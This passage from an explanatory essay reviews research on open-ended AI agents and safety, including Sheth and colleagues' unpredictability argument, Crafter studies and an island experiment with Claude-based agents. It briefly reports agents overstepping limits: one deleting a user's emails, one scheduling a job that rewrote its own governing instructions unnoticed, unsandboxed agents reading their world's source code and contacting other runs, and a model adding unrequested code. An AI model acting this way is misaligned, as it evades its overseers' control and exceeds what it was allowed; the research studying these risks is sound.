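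In this system, the agents could not edit the selection rule or the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

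### Unpredictable by definition?

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable and that safety work must come before deployment. Their argument starts from the novelty condition. If someone tests a system today and then stops learning about it, every result will eventually be followed by one that is harder for that person to predict. A safety certificate based on today's results may therefore not cover what the system produces next year.

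They add that the results are hard to trace. A small early change can redirect the whole process, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause. An open-ended system also has no fixed objective to compare with what people want, and its values may shift as it develops.

The formal argument that an open-ended system is unpredictable applies only to an observer who has stopped watching it. The learnability condition guarantees that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what the system does. The argument therefore supports the paper's call for continuous testing more than the idea that nobody can anticipate such a system.

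The condition also sets no minimum for how much harder to predict the results must become. Prediction errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it, although the later results are barely harder to predict than the earlier ones. And results can be surprising without being dangerous, as with an endless supply of original poems. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment.

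Their examples come from agents that are at most partly open-ended. One agent, built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. That was a memory failure, and an agent that didn't seek novelty could have made the same mistake. In a more relevant example, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later.

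Sheth and colleagues also describe an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must make the third worse. They present this as a structural fact but don't prove it. In one of the ActSafe experiments, a safety limit made exploration faster by keeping the agent out of regions that were both dangerous and useless. The trade-off is common but depends on where the useful discoveries are.

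### Can people steer the search?

Designers can respond to the warning by constraining the search. Sheth and colleagues themselves propose keeping exploration within a set distance of behaviour known to be safe, as safe-exploration methods do, and limiting how much each result may differ from the one before. The second proposal has the same weakness as a reference policy that developers keep resetting, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

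Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system include a part that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. The case of agent 114 shows that this part must also not depend on information that the agents can alter.

Another reply is to let human judgment of what is interesting guide the search, so that the system has no single number to game. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, two systems that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions, do this with language models, which have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting. Zhang and colleagues cite both for the view that pursuing a numerical measure often ends badly.

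But the model of interestingness is learned, so the original argument about exploration bonuses applies to it too. The model has the least data on results unlike anything people have written about, which are the results an open-ended search is supposed to find. Sheth and colleagues warn that such models may favour results that are novel but uninformative or misleading. Even a model that judged interestingness perfectly would be a poor safeguard, because a method for making a dangerous virus could be extremely interesting.

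Sheth and colleagues also respond to three opposing views:

- Groups of open-ended agents may learn to cooperate without outside control. They answer that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer or freer one.
- Open-ended search can make AI safer by finding weaknesses. They accept this, and researchers already reward novelty in automated safety tests of language models to find weak spots that narrower searches miss. They add that the same search can produce failures that are harder to predict.
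- Constraints may be ineffective, or may cost more in lost discoveries than they save. They answer that they want early analysis of the risks and not broad limits on development.

The second view is the most persuasive, as long as the search runs where its discoveries can do no harm. The same argument supports letting people label a language model's unfamiliar responses before release.

### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

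People explore in open-ended ways without any designed bonus. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people with reinforcement-learning agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without being told the game's objectives or shown a score.

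The researchers trained three groups of 13 agents, running each agent for a million steps. One group received a bonus for visiting varied states, another received a bonus related to information gain, and the third received a reward tailored to the game's achievements. Adults outscored both groups of bonus-trained agents on all five measures of exploration, which covered achievements and how much of the map a player visited. The agents with the tailored reward beat the bonus-trained agents on most measures and matched the adults on one.

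Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities for every player:

- entropy, meaning the variety of states the player had visited
- empowerment, or control over what happens next
- information gain, which they approximated with the logarithm of a count

In the 2025 version, people with higher entropy and empowerment made more progress, but people with higher information gain did not. The measure of information gain may explain this, because a player can score highly by trying many different actions that do nothing. An action tried n times in a state scores ln(1 + n) in total, so ten different actions tried once each score 6.9, while one action tried ten times scores 2.4.

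In the journal version, which Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, all three quantities correlated with greater progress in both adults and children aged 8 to 12. In children, entropy and empowerment were still more strongly related to progress. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that novelty is a better guide early in exploration and control is better later.

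These are correlations, so the causation could run the other way. A player who makes better tools will reach more kinds of states and have more control over them, whatever the player was seeking. The results still suggest that the standard bonuses miss much of what makes people good explorers. People also know beforehand that trees provide wood and that skeletons are probably dangerous, whereas the agents had to learn this.

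### Thirty hours on an island

Language models already have that kind of knowledge, and they may explore widely without a bonus. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every agent was a copy of a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and controlled a body through text commands. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task or reward. A file described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever one stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

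Every hour, the island reset to its original state and the agent's conversation started over. Only the agent's own files remained, including its notes on what it had done and learned.

The agents climbed, built towers, arranged cubes into pictures, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments on the island's physics. Eight reached the highest point. One agent spent most of its time making a different picture on the ground each hour.

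Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four one-hour tasks, and compared them with 13 identical agents that had never seen the island:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 agents failed | More than half failed |
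| Build the tallest tower | Similar results | Similar results |

The agents kept what they had learned in their notes. The island starts with enough cubes for only two towers, but an agent can make more cubes by throwing the rock hard enough. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, it built two towers instead of six. The comparison doesn't show that free exploration teaches more than assigned practice would, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks.

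Some notes were wrong. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised its later selves not to waste time on it. It never reached a platform, although the other twelve agents learned to. It stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected its mistake, like the Bayes-optimal agent that gives up on an action after a discouraging trial. A bonus for rarely tried actions might have helped here.

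Five agents without the file telling them to be curious, and with a shorter set of instructions, still took up a similar range of activities. The choice of model mattered more, as agents running on GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things even with the file. Cloos and colleagues don't identify what in Opus 4.7 produces the behaviour. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind it.

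In Cloos and colleagues' early runs, which had no sandbox, some agents read the source code of their world, some found other runs of the experiment and began interacting with them, and some worked out that they were the subjects of an experiment. The researchers don't say how many agents did so, but the agents weren't rewarded for novelty. In response, the researchers ran every agent in a sandbox with no access to the internet or to other runs. Removing the exploration bonus from a capable agent therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the situations its designers expect.

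Six agents on the island also discovered that a block thrown in the middle of a jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this. GPT-5.5 had written that part of the code and added the effect without being asked. Designers can't test a safeguard against a feature they don't know about, and such features may become more common as AI writes more of the software that agents use. The effect was harmless on the island, and the agents recorded it in notes that the researchers could read. Cloos and colleagues argue that agents should explore freely only in environments built for that purpose, and not when controlling a car on a road or a robot in a factory.
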